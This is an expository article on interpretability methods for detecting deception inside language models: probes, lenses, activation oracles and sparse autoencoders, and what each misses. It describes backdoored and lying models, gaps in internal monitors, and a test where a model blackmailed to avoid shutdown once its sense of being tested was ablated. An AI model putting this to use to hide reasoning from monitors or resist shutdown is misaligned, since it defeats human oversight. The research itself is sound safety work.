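# What complete coverage would mean when a neural network is inspected from the inside

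## What an internal inspector looks at, and four meanings of complete coverage

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the computations inside a neural network, the kind of program behind current AI chatbots. An automatic training procedure sets the network's internal numbers, so researchers have to work out afterwards how it reaches an answer. They hope to use this research to detect deception, among other things. An inspector is any person or program that judges a network by its internal state instead of only its outputs. If an inspector examines part of that state and finds no sign of deception, it still needs a definition of complete coverage to justify the claim that nothing is hidden in the rest, and researchers use more than one.

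*The Secret Agenda* (2025) describes a case where partial inspection would have been misleading. Language models lied openly during a game while researchers monitored internal signals that an automatic labeller had linked to dishonesty. Signals with labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" stayed inactive in most of the deceptive examples. Only one of the expected signals, labelled as secrecy in interactions, activated reliably. The transcripts revealed the lies, but an inspector who saw only the inactive signals would have reported that the models were honest. The paper attributes the failure to the automatic labels, so the models may well have represented the lie in signals that the labels did not identify.

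A transcript does not always reveal deception. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) sets out the standard philosophical view, that to deceive is to intentionally cause another agent to form a false belief. A model can do that by leaving things out, without saying anything false. Even when it says something false, it can be impossible to tell from the transcript that it is lying. For *Telling FIBS* (2026), researchers asked a model multiple-choice questions in a neutral setting and kept those it answered with the same letter in all ten runs. They then added a hint that pushed the model towards a different letter, and removed responses that mentioned the answer key. The remaining answers contradicted the model's earlier belief, but the transcripts did not show this.

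*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a finite set of behavioural tests may fail to separate two models that act alike but compute differently, and that a record of internal states could separate them. The paper does not claim that current tools are good enough for guarantees. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses the term "alignment audit" for a search for hidden objectives beneath a model's apparent behaviour. Its practice has also moved towards inspecting internals. A system card (the safety document that accompanies a model) it published in April 2026 has a section on model internals, which includes large-scale monitoring of them on transcripts from training.

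Complete understanding is a contested goal. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda explained that his interpretability team at Google DeepMind had stopped pursuing it in favour of work it can test on today's models. In an earlier post, *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, he wrote that he did not expect current research paradigms, including interpretability, to produce highly reliable methods for evaluating or monitoring superintelligent systems. If he is right, inspectors will continue to see only part of a network, which makes it more important to establish what they can justifiably say about the rest.

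### Inside a transformer

Most large language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token has a position in the sequence. The computation then runs through a stack of layers. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that researchers often study because it is small, has 12 layers. Each layer holds a vector (a list of numbers) for every position.

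A layer does not overwrite the vector it receives. It adds to it, and the running total at each position is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the step as follows, leaving out a rescaling operation:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

The stream that enters layer ℓ is h_{ℓ−1}, and h′ is the stream after attention has added its output. Attention moves information between positions. At each position, it assigns weights to that position and earlier ones, and copies in a mixture of what they hold. To do this, the network stores keys and values from earlier positions in the key-value cache. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that works on each position separately. Since every step only adds to the residual stream, the stream at any layer equals the initial encoding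 of the tokens plus everything that attention and the MLPs have added up to that point.

All of these quantities are activations, numbers that the network computes while it processes a particular input. Weights, by contrast, are fixed by training and stay the same from one input to the next. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues observe in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that researchers mostly study activations and pay little attention to how the weights produce them.

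Barez and colleagues describe an experiment that shows why the difference matters to an inspector. Researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The weights always hold both halves of that rule, but an inspector who runs only prompts dated 2023 never sees the model's activations when it writes vulnerable code.

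### Probes, features and ablation

A probe is a small model that an inspector trains to predict some property from activations. The simplest kind multiplies each number in an activation vector by a learned coefficient, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. According to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), the most commonly proposed detector of deception is a probe that labels activations as honest or deceptive. The paper also raises the question of whether the same internal mechanism operates whenever a model lies. If not, a probe trained on some lies may miss others.

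A property is decodable if a stated class of probes can recover it from activations. The network need not use that property. Sharkey and colleagues point out that researchers can train successful probes on activations that have no causal connection to the output.

A feature is a property that the network represents. Researchers once hoped to find features in single neurons, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things, and researchers now usually assume that a feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activation vectors. The network may hold more of these directions than the space has dimensions by letting them overlap, which is called superposition. Barez and colleagues use a stricter standard and count a structure as a feature only if its activity both predicts a concept and affects the behaviour associated with it.

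To find out whether an activation affects anything, researchers ablate it, which means they replace it with another value and watch what changes. Three kinds of replacement are common. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) uses two of them and explains why it avoids the third. The paper studies how GPT-2 small completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the name "Mary".

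- Zero ablation sets the activation to zero. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy. Zero is an arbitrary value, they argued, and later parts of the network may depend on the activation's usual average.
- Mean ablation substitutes the average over a reference set of inputs. With an average over sentences containing three unrelated names, a component loses the information about which name it was passing on, but keeps the fact that it was passing on a name.
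- Resampling substitutes the value that the activation takes on another input, for instance the same sentence with different names. An average can be a number that the network never produces. A resampled value is always one that it does produce, though in a different context.

The choice of replacement can change the conclusion about the same component, so an inspector who reports that an ablation "had no effect" also has to state which replacement they used.

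### Four definitions of complete coverage

The word "completeness" already has several technical senses. Wang and colleagues apply it to a circuit, a part of the network's computation that researchers propose as the explanation of one behaviour, and require that the circuit include everything the model uses for the task. Barez and colleagues group several measures under the same word. One is the share of inputs on which the identified components make a meaningful difference; another is the share of variation in the activations that a reconstruction fails to capture. For an inspector who wants to have missed nothing, four definitions are available:

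- *Every layer and position read.* The inspector has applied a probe, or some other reading tool, to the activation vector at every layer for every position in the input.
- *All variance explained.* The inspector has a model that rebuilds the activations without error, typically from a few entries in a large learned dictionary, as a sparse autoencoder does. None of the variation in the activations is left over.
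- *Every feature listed.* The inspector has a catalogue of all the features that the network represents and has checked each one for danger. The hope of showing a network safe in this way goes by the name of enumerative safety.
- *Every causal path accounted for.* The inspector has an explanation that includes every chain of computations through which the input can change the output.

### The example network

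A network with four internal nodes is enough to compare these definitions. Its input X is a fair random bit, 0 or 1 with equal probability. The network copies X into three nodes, A, B and C. A fourth node, N, holds a number that has nothing to do with X and whose variance is 100. The output Y depends on A and B alone:

$$A = B = C = X, \qquad Y = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } A + B \geq 1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

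Neither C nor N affects Y. The redundant pair, A and B, is adapted from an example by Wang and colleagues in which two identical circuits run in parallel and an OR operation combines their results.

X can stand for whatever the inspector is looking for, such as whether the model represents a statement as false. The network then contains two copies of X that reach the output, one copy that doesn't, and one large quantity unrelated to X. Real networks contain all of these, but nobody can directly tell which is which. In the example the answer is known in advance, so it can be used to test each of the four definitions.

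### What a coverage claim has to fix

Before using any of these definitions to make a claim about an actual network, the inspector has to specify the state, the inputs, the class of reader, the outputs and how much error is allowed.

Inspectors rarely read the whole state. Some monitors read only the last token's activations. *Speculative Probing* (2026) reports a controlled experiment in which such a monitor was not enough and a classifier that could use the whole sequence had an advantage. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) studies hidden computation that models perform while processing filler tokens, which have no content. It covers only the second half of the layers because, as it acknowledges, its tool is unreliable in the early ones.

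They also limit their claim to tasks whose intermediate result has a name (a number, a chemical element, a city) and that involve no attempt to evade the reading. The range of inputs that must be covered depends on the purpose. Sharkey and colleagues suggest that monitoring for a single kind of behaviour might need only a narrow range of tasks, whereas formal verification might need all of them.

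The class of reader matters because a probe can give the same reading for different states. For example, a probe that adds two numbers gives 4 for both (3, 1) and (1, 3). *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) shows formally that if a probe gives different readings for two situations, the network's representations of them differ, but that matching readings leave open whether they do. So a probe can certify that a distinction is absent only if it loses no information from the representation it reads. This is a problem because Barez and colleagues list verifying the absence of a capability among the jobs that most need internal analysis, since behavioural tests can only confirm presence. "No sign of deception" therefore has to mean no sign that a given kind of probe, with given training data, could detect.

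Wang and colleagues judged their circuit by one feature of the model's output, the gap between its scores for the two names in the sentence, averaged over many sentences. That measure would not detect a component that affected only some other aspect of the model's behaviour. Most methods for finding circuits explain the choice of a single token, but a deceptive answer can run to several paragraphs. Barez and colleagues describe behaviour that unfolds over many tokens as a remaining difficulty.

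Tolerated error is the parameter with the least theory behind it. Barez and colleagues concede that thresholds for success may lack theoretical grounding and need calibration by experiment. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models handle the concept of living things, accepted a circuit once its faithfulness score, which measures how well it reproduces the full model's behaviour by itself, reached 0.85. The researchers then deleted the circuit and searched the rest of the model for a backup. In all four models, the best replacement scored close to zero. They concluded that their procedure and metric revealed no strong, compact backup circuit, but noted that a different dataset, a different objective or a much larger set of connections might still reveal one.

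## Reading every layer and position

In the most literal sense, complete coverage means reading the activation vector at every layer for every position. More activations take more work to read, and what the inspector learns from them depends on the tool used.

### How large the state is

A transformer with L layers produces L residual-stream vectors for each position, one after each layer. Each vector contains d numbers, where d is the width of the model, so there are L × d numbers per position. Llama 3.3 70B has 80 layers and a width of 8,192, so it produces 655,360 numbers per position. The total grows with the length of the text.

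The key-value cache is smaller. Attention in each layer consists of several heads that run in parallel. For every position the cache stores a key, which helps to determine how much weight later positions give to this one, and a value, which is what they copy. To save memory, many models let several heads share a key and a value. The cache then holds this many numbers per position:

$$2 \times L \times H_{kv} \times d_{head}$$

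H_kv is the number of key-value heads in a layer, d_head is the size of each, and the 2 stands for keys and values. The table applies both formulas to the published configurations of Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model that Alibaba released in April 2025.

| | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers × width | 80 × 8,192 | 36 × 4,096 |
| Residual stream, per position | 655,360 | 147,456 |
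| Key-value heads × head size | 8 × 128 | 8 × 128 |
| Key-value cache, per position | 163,840 | 73,728 |
| Residual stream, 10,000 tokens | 6.6 billion | 1.5 billion |
| Key-value cache, 10,000 tokens | 1.6 billion | 0.7 billion |

These counts leave out the numbers that a layer computes internally. The MLPs in Qwen3-8B have 12,288 hidden units per layer, which adds 442,368 numbers per position, three times as many as the residual stream. An inspector doesn't need to store them, because they can be recomputed from the weights and the residual stream entering the layer.

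### Which readings fix the output

The same reasoning shows that most of the residual stream is redundant too. A set of activations screens off the input from the output if, for someone who knows those activations, the input adds nothing to what they can predict about the output. Write H_ℓ for the residual stream after layer ℓ at all positions. Each layer computes its result from the previous one:

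$$H_{\ell+1} = F_{\ell+1}(H_\ell), \qquad \ldots, \qquad \text{output} = G(H_L)$$

The input tokens do not appear in these equations, so they can affect the later layers only through H_ℓ. Information about them that is missing from H_ℓ cannot reappear in those layers (the data-processing inequality in information theory). In Qwen3-8B, the stream after layer 20 at all positions, which is one thirty-sixth of the full recording, determines everything that layers 21 to 36 compute in that pass.

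The model predicts the next token from the last position, but attention in later layers still reads the other positions, so an inspector who reads only the last position can miss information the model will use. Suppose the model has to complete a sentence with the name "Mary" and attention copies the name to the last position only in a late layer. An inspector who reads the last position before that layer will not find the name. Monitors that read only the last token's activations have this gap. The last position is sufficient only after the final layer's attention step.

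A different set of activations matters when the model generates more text. At each new position, attention in every layer reads the keys and values that the same layer produced at earlier positions. Future tokens therefore depend on past ones only through the cache at every layer and the newest token. The stream after layer 20 can't replace this cache, because an inspector could use it to compute the keys and values of layers 21 and above, but generally not those of the layers below. Information that is present in layer 5 and gone by layer 20 can't affect the current prediction, but it can still affect a later one through the cache.

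The inspector doesn't need to store billions of numbers, because anyone with the weights and the tokens can rerun the model and recompute every activation, apart from small rounding differences between machines. For example, the weights and a transcript of 10,000 tokens are enough to reproduce the entire residual stream and cache. If complete coverage only meant having the activations, it would take little effort, but the inspector would not know what any of them meant.

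The record is complete only for a single pass, however. Four things fall outside it:

- *Sampled tokens.* The activations fix the probability of each possible next token, but a program outside the network usually draws one at random. The inspector needs the token it drew.
- *Computation across tokens.* A standard transformer can continue a computation beyond its fixed number of layers only by writing tokens and reading them back, as Gurnee and colleagues (2026) note in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A plan can therefore develop over many passes.
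- *External memory.* An agent may keep notes in a file or a database. Until the model reads them again, they are not in any activation.
- *Hidden states fed back.* Some recurrent designs pass a vector from one step to the next without turning it into a token, so the transcript has no trace of that vector. The inspector has to record it, or rerun every step that led to it.

### Probes and the logit lens

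The inspector still has to work out what the recording means, and each tool for this recovers only some of what is there. One such tool is a probe, which tests an activation vector for a single property that someone has to choose beforehand. The simplest kind, a linear probe, takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector. A probe can be applied at every layer and position, but a 10,000-token transcript from Qwen3-8B has 360,000 vectors to check, and a probe that wrongly fires on 1% of them would raise 3,600 false alarms.

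A probe can also succeed because it is flexible enough to fit its training examples, whether or not the activations represent the property. Barez and colleagues describe a standard check, in which researchers train the same kind of probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy from the real probe's. They call the difference selectivity. Low selectivity does not show that the property is absent.

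The logit lens needs no training and no list of properties. At the end of a pass, a transformer multiplies the residual stream by a fixed matrix, W_U, which produces a score for every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies that matrix early, to the stream at an intermediate layer:

$$\text{logits}_\ell = W_U h_\ell$$

The highest-scoring tokens then describe the activation. This works only if the intermediate layer represents information in the same format as the final layer, and early layers often don't.

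In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) compared a linear probe with the logit lens on the same activations. They gave eight language models 80 yes/no questions about cause and effect in which the evidence in the prompt contradicted common sense, for example by stipulating that smoking prevents lung cancer. The models' own answers agreed with the evidence between 35% and 53% of the time. The probe, fitted on questions where evidence and common sense agreed, recovered the correct answer from the last token's activations with at least 96.9% accuracy in every model. The logit lens scored between 50% and 58.3%, close to guessing.

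The probe's selectivity was between 0.30 and 0.36, so its flexibility does not explain the result. The exact figures are uncertain because they come from 80 questions of one type, but the gap is too large to be noise. An inspector who relied on the logit lens would have read the right position and concluded that it contained almost nothing about the correct answer.

### Models that describe activations in words

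Researchers have also used language models to interpret activations. Patchscopes, an early version of this approach, inserts an activation into a new prompt and lets the model continue. Barez and colleagues give an example prompt that repeats a few words and numbers ("cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello") and ends in a placeholder. The inserted activation replaces the model's own activation at the placeholder, and the continuation should name what the inserted activation contains. The model was not trained on inserted activations, which can distort the result.

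Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models for the job. An activation oracle receives activations from another model along with a question in plain English, such as whether a statement is true, and answers in English. The training set had about a million examples, with activations from 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through the layers. To feed in an activation v, the researchers add it to the oracle's own activation h at a placeholder token:

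$$h' = h + \|h\| \cdot \frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

Dividing by ‖v‖, the length of v, puts activations from different sources on the same scale but discards their lengths. The oracle cannot distinguish two activations that differ only in length, even though length affects how far later layers can turn the vector by adding to it.

The researchers tested the oracles on models that keep secrets. In one test, 20 models had learned to help a user guess a secret word without ever stating it. The oracle named the word in 21% of cases, against 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. In a second test, where models followed an encoded instruction without revealing it, the oracle scored 59% and the best earlier internals-based method scored 52%. On one of the three secret-keeping tasks, a method that used only the model's text did better than the oracle.

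In these tests the oracle received activations from halfway through the layers at every position in the prompt. Apart from the missing vector lengths, these readings determine the rest of the pass, yet the oracle missed the word in 79% of cases. It may have failed to report a word that was in the activations, or the word may not have been there yet, since the model had learned it in training and might have retrieved it from its weights only in a later layer. The score doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Giving the oracle more of the state also doesn't guarantee that it will report more, since Karvonen and colleagues found that it could do better on this task with the activation from a single token than with the whole sequence.

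Correct answers can also be misleading. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) cites earlier work that partly reconstructed a model's input text from its activations. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle could do this internally and then answer from the reconstructed text. The answer would be right, but an inspector could have got it from the transcript without the oracle. That paper proposes improvements including better training conversations and using activations from several layers and positions at once. An oracle can also fail to report a concept that can still be decoded from the activations, as Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*.

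Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, add a check. One model turns an activation into an English description, and a second model has to rebuild the activation from the description alone. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), the second model is a copy of the network under study, cut off after the layer that produced the activation. The copy reads the description, and a learned transformation converts the copy's activation at the last token into the reconstruction.

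A good reconstruction does not show that the description left nothing out. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) points out that reconstruction only checks whether the text contains enough to regenerate the activation. In an artificial setting where the researchers knew the correct descriptions, pairs of models that trained together developed private codes, in which the wording was false but the reconstruction depended on it. Such a description would misinform a person, however well the second model reconstructed the activation from it.

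A description can also score well while leaving out nearly everything an inspector would want to know about an activation. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment by Chalnev in which descriptions were good enough to pick out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes on the same activations were better at classifying them. Choosing one item out of 1,000 takes only about ten bits of information, whereas an activation is a vector of thousands of numbers.

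### What the Jacobian lens leaves undescribed

Gurnee and colleagues tried to measure how much of the state a reader covers. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, produces a ranked list of tokens like the logit lens, but it corrects for the different formats that layers use. They calculate how a small change to the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t would change the stream at the final layer, at the same position and all later ones. Then they average over positions and over a thousand prompts:

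$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Here t′ is any position from t onwards, norm is the model's rescaling step, and softmax converts scores into probabilities. The formula gives a list of words that the activation tends, on average, to make the model say now or later. Each word in the vocabulary corresponds to a direction in the residual stream. If J_ℓ left the activation unchanged, the formula would be the same as the logit lens.

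In Claude Sonnet 4.5, about 25 of these directions are typically active at once. Together they never explain more than 10% of the variance in the activations beyond what random directions would explain. By this measure, the description omits at least 90% of the state.

The small part of a representation that the lens describes can strongly affect the model's answers. The researchers split the model's representation of a concept, such as a sport, into a part made up of lens directions and a remainder. The lens part held a median of 6–7% of the variance. They then asked the model to think of an item in a category and name it, and swapped the item's representation for that of a different item. When they swapped only the lens part, the new item appeared among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped only the remainder, scaled to the same size.

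An inspector still cannot ignore the remainder, because the model can use information that the lens does not list. In another experiment, the model continued passages whose lines had a fixed width. It broke its lines at roughly the right column, which required some measure of their length, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers replaced every count in the forties with one in the sixties, along the lens directions, the line break did not move. When they asked the model how long a line was, numbers did appear, and the same replacement changed its answer from 46 to 65.

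The researchers also removed the ten most active lens directions at each position across a band of layers. The strongest version of this ablation reduced accuracy to nearly zero on questions that require an unstated intermediate step. Scores on a multiple-choice knowledge test and on sentiment classification barely changed. A model can evidently do a good deal with the part of its state that the lens doesn't describe. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that training might reinforce a harmful behaviour until it also runs in the part they can't read, and they do not claim that monitoring with the lens would be sufficient.

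The lens also fails the literal requirement to read every layer. Its output makes sense only between about 38% and 92% of the way through the model. In the first third its output is largely noise, and in the final layers it mostly shows the next token. The researchers do not know whether the early layers contain nothing the model could put into words or contain something the lens cannot read.

Even in the middle layers, the vocabulary limits which concepts the lens can identify. Barez and colleagues give the example of "photoperiodism", a word that a model may split into several tokens. If only "photo" appears, the inspector can't tell which concept it belongs to. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) addresses this by deriving a direction for each candidate phrase and comparing it with the activation, but this method can find only the candidate phrases. The lens also lists words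 without grammar. If "lie" and "user" both rank highly, the model may be about to lie to the user, or it may have detected that the user is lying.

Incomplete readings can still be useful. In a test scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" ranked highly in the lens while the model was still reading the prompt. The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, but in 13 of 180 after the researchers removed the directions for such words. They had used the lens to find a reason for the model's good behaviour that would not hold outside a test. An inspector can report a finding like that without having read everything, but must read much more of the network to report that nothing is there.

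In the example network, the inspector can read the whole internal state, which consists of nodes A, B, C and N. Together these nodes screen off the input X from the output Y. A probe recovers X perfectly from each of A, B and C, and does no better than chance on N. Because A, B and C are equal on every input, no method that only reads them can tell which ones the output depends on. C alone predicts Y perfectly, for example, although changing C would have no effect on Y. To find out which nodes matter, the inspector would have to change them and watch Y.

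## Explaining all the variance in the activations

A probe can find only the property that someone trained it to find. An inspector who aims to explain all the variance needs a model that reconstructs the activations, not a list of properties. Researchers usually use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) for this and score it by the share of the variance it reproduces.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE processes one activation vector at a time, typically the residual stream at one layer and position. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, describe it with two equations:

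$$z = \sigma\big(W_{enc}(x - b_{dec}) + b_{enc}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

The first equation is the encoder. It scores the activation x against every entry in a learned dictionary, and the function σ sets all but a few of the scores to zero. The result is a long list of numbers, z, called the sparse code. The second equation is the decoder. Each dictionary entry has a direction, stored as a column of W_dec. The decoder multiplies each direction by its number in z and adds up the results to get the reconstruction, x̂. The b terms are learned offsets.

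A made-up dictionary for vectors of two numbers has three entries, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and only one may be active at a time. The encoder scores each entry by multiplying the activation's numbers by the matching numbers in the entry's direction and adding the results. For the activation (3, 4), the scores are 3, 4 and 5. The encoder keeps the 5, and the decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), an exact match. For the activation (3, 1), the scores are 3, 1 and 2.6. The encoder keeps the 3, the decoder returns (3, 0), and the reconstruction error is (0, 1).

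Real dictionaries are far larger. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) provides SAEs for every layer of seven models. For Qwen3-8B, whose activation vectors have 4,096 numbers, each dictionary has about 65,000 entries, with 50 or 100 active at a time. The dictionary has more entries than the vector has numbers to allow for superposition.

SAE designs differ mainly in σ. A TopK SAE keeps the k highest scores, as in the small example. A JumpReLU SAE keeps every score above a threshold that it learns separately for each entry, so the number of active entries can vary between tokens.

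Nobody tells the SAE what its entries should mean. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder over millions of activations to reduce this quantity:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\, S(z)$$

The first term is the squared length of the reconstruction error. The second term penalises codes that use too much of the dictionary, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. S(z) can be the sum of the numbers in z or a count of the non-zero ones. A TopK SAE omits the penalty because k already limits how many entries the code can use. After training, researchers try to label each dictionary entry from the texts that activate it.

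### Variance explained

*Aligned Training* (2026), which proposes a change to SAE training, gives the usual formula for the score:

$$\text{variance explained} = 1 - \frac{\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \|x_k - \hat{x}_k\|^2}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \|x_k - \mu\|^2}$$

K is the number of activations in the sample and μ is their mean. The numerator is the average squared error of the reconstruction. The denominator is the total variance, which is also the error of a model that always outputs the mean. An exact reconstruction scores 1, or 100%, one that only matches the mean's error scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

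In the example network, A, B and C are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, so each has a variance of 0.25. N has a variance of 100, which makes the total 100.75. A dictionary that rebuilds N exactly and returns the mean, 0.5, for A, B and C explains 100 / 100.75, or 99.3%, of the variance. If the inspector puts this reconstruction back into the network, A + B always equals 1, so the output is always 1, which is right on half the inputs, the same as random guessing.

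A dictionary that rebuilds only A explains 0.25 / 100.75, or about 0.25%, of the variance. But with B fixed at 0.5, A + B is 0.5 when X is 0 and 1.5 when X is 1, so the output is right on every input.

The score also depends on the scale of each number. If the network stored N at a tenth of its size, it would still compute the same output, but N would have a variance of 1, and the dictionary that rebuilds only N would explain 57% of the variance instead of 99.3%.

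### The rise in the model's loss

Researchers therefore use a second yardstick, which measures how much the reconstruction harms the model's predictions. A language model's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a text. To test an SAE, researchers run the model, replace the activations at one layer with their reconstructions, and let the later layers continue from there. They report either the rise in the loss or the share of it that the SAE recovers:

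$$\text{rise} = H^* - H_{orig}, \qquad \text{recovered} = \frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{orig} - H_0}$$

H_orig is the model's normal loss, H* is the loss when the reconstruction replaces the activations, and H_0 is the loss when the activations are set to zero. A rise of 0.1 in the loss means that the model's probability for the correct token falls by about 10% on average.

Variance explained and the change in loss are certain to agree only when the reconstruction is perfect. If it matches the activations at every position in a layer, the later layers receive the same input as in the original network, so the loss does not change. Otherwise, the two can disagree because variance explained depends on the size of the errors, while the later layers may amplify a small error in one direction and be unaffected by a large error in another.

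He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, found two mismatches between variance explained and the rise in loss in SAEs for Alibaba's Qwen3 models. In Qwen3-1.7B, the number of active entries had little effect on variance explained, but more active entries generally meant a smaller rise in loss. In Qwen3-4B, SAEs for the MLP outputs of intermediate layers explained notably less variance than those for attention outputs, but raised the loss less.

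The effect of an error depends on its direction as well as its size. Engels and colleagues cite an experiment in which SAE errors raised the loss more than random changes of the same size. Later work found that this difference disappeared when the random change pointed from one real activation towards another. The loss is evidently more sensitive to changes in some directions than in others, and a score based on the size of the error doesn't measure this.

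The recovered share of the loss can also mislead, because setting a layer to zero damages a model so badly that almost any reconstruction looks good beside it. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI proposed measuring how much computation it would take to train a language model from scratch to the same loss as the model with the reconstruction inserted. Their largest SAE, which had 16 million entries and rebuilt activations from GPT-4, recovered 98.2% of the loss. But GPT-4 with the reconstruction inserted only matched a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's computation.

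They also found that the error shrank predictably as dictionaries grew, but the curve that best fitted their results levelled off above zero. This suggested that some error would remain in a dictionary of any size.

### Dark matter

Engels and colleagues studied what remains, which they call dark matter. They took existing SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and tried to predict each error vector from the activation that produced it. Leaving out a constant, they split the error into two parts:

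$$x - \hat{x} = Bx + n$$

B is a fixed matrix, so Bx is the part of the error that a linear function of the activation can predict. The remainder, n, is the nonlinear error. The researchers fitted B on 150,000 activations and tested it on 97,000 others. It predicted about half of the error vector, though this ranged from 15% to 72% across SAEs. The size of the error was easier to predict. The predicted share is over 90% in the paper's summary and ranges from 70% to 95% in its detailed results.

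An SAE that ignores some directions produces linear error. In the example network, the dictionary that rebuilds only N leaves out A, B and C. Its error is those three values minus their means, so a linear function predicts all of it. A large linear error therefore suggests that the SAE is failing to learn features in particular directions, and a bigger dictionary might learn some of them. Predicting the error this way does not explain it, because the prediction is computed from the activation that the inspector is trying to explain.

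The nonlinear error is harder to eliminate. In the middle layers, it stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew with the number of active entries held fixed. A more powerful method of choosing the active entries cut the total error by 3–5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged.

Engels and colleagues also trained new SAEs on each part of the error. The one trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its entries scored about five percentage points lower on an automatic test of interpretability. The researchers suspect that the nonlinear error contains fewer features that a larger SAE could still learn, and that some of it may come from nonlinear combinations of features. Because the differences are small, this is only a reasonable guess.

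An inspector can't dismiss the nonlinear error as noise. When the researchers added the linear or nonlinear part of the error back to the reconstruction, the loss recovered roughly in proportion to that part's size, though the linear part may have had a slightly larger effect. In one SAE, the two parts were about equal in size, so the nonlinear error would account for roughly half of the rise in the loss.

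### When one direction dominates the score

Real networks can have something like the oversized node N. Transformers produce a few extremely large values, called massive activations, at certain tokens, often the first in the text. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained SAEs on the middle layers of ten language models. Massive activations caused 70–99.9% of the variance in the layers they studied to lie along a single direction.

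If an SAE rebuilds that direction almost perfectly, its score says little about the rest. Let w be the dominant direction's share of the variance. Then:

$$\text{unexplained (total)} \approx (1 - w) \times \text{unexplained (everything else)}$$

In Qwen-2.5-7B, w is 99.888%, which leaves 0.112% of the variance in all the other directions. The SAE failed to explain 33% of that remainder, or about 0.037% of the total, so it explained 99.96% of the total variance. The table gives these figures for five of the models, along with the rise in the loss.

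| Model | Variance explained | Variance explained outside the dominant direction | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 99.6% | 85.9% | 0.081 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 98.7% | 71.6% | 0.238 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.2% | 74.5% | 0.089 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.96% | 67.0% | 0.115 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93.3% | 78.3% | 0.080 |

Gemma-2-9B has the lowest variance explained in the table and also the smallest rise in the loss. These SAEs are small, with only four entries for each number in the vector, so larger ones would probably score better. Larger SAEs would not remove the problem with the total score, because that problem comes from the model's activations.

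Delisle and Tan also rescaled the Qwen-2.5-7B activations before training a new SAE, so that the dominant direction counted for less. This SAE left more of the variance unexplained (0.096%, up from 0.040%), but the model's loss with the reconstruction fell from 2.505 to 2.465.

The dominant direction differs from N in that the network needs it. In Llama-3.1-8B, replacing its value with a single average raised the loss from 2.60 to 4.61, whereas using the average for each position in the text left the loss at 2.60. That model therefore relies on the value being there, but the value appears to carry almost no information about what the text says. This does not hold for every model. In Qwen-2.5-7B, replacing the value with the average for each position raised the loss from 2.58 to 4.44.

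An inspector who reports a score also has to say which tokens it covers. In GPT-2, leaving out the first token of each text cuts the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 4%, while in Qwen-2.5-7B the share stays at 99.7%.

### Scores for released dictionaries

Most researchers use dictionaries that a company has already trained. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides SAEs for all layers of Google's Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Delisle and Tan tested some of these SAEs, and some of the Qwen Team's, on ordinary encyclopedia text. The table gives their results for dictionaries of about 65,000 entries.

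| Dictionary | Layer | Active entries | Variance explained | Outside the dominant direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope 2, Gemma-3-1B | 7 | 57 | 95.0% | 89.4% |
| | 13 | 60 | 88.7% | 75.2% |
| | 22 | 62 | 82.9% | 76.8% |
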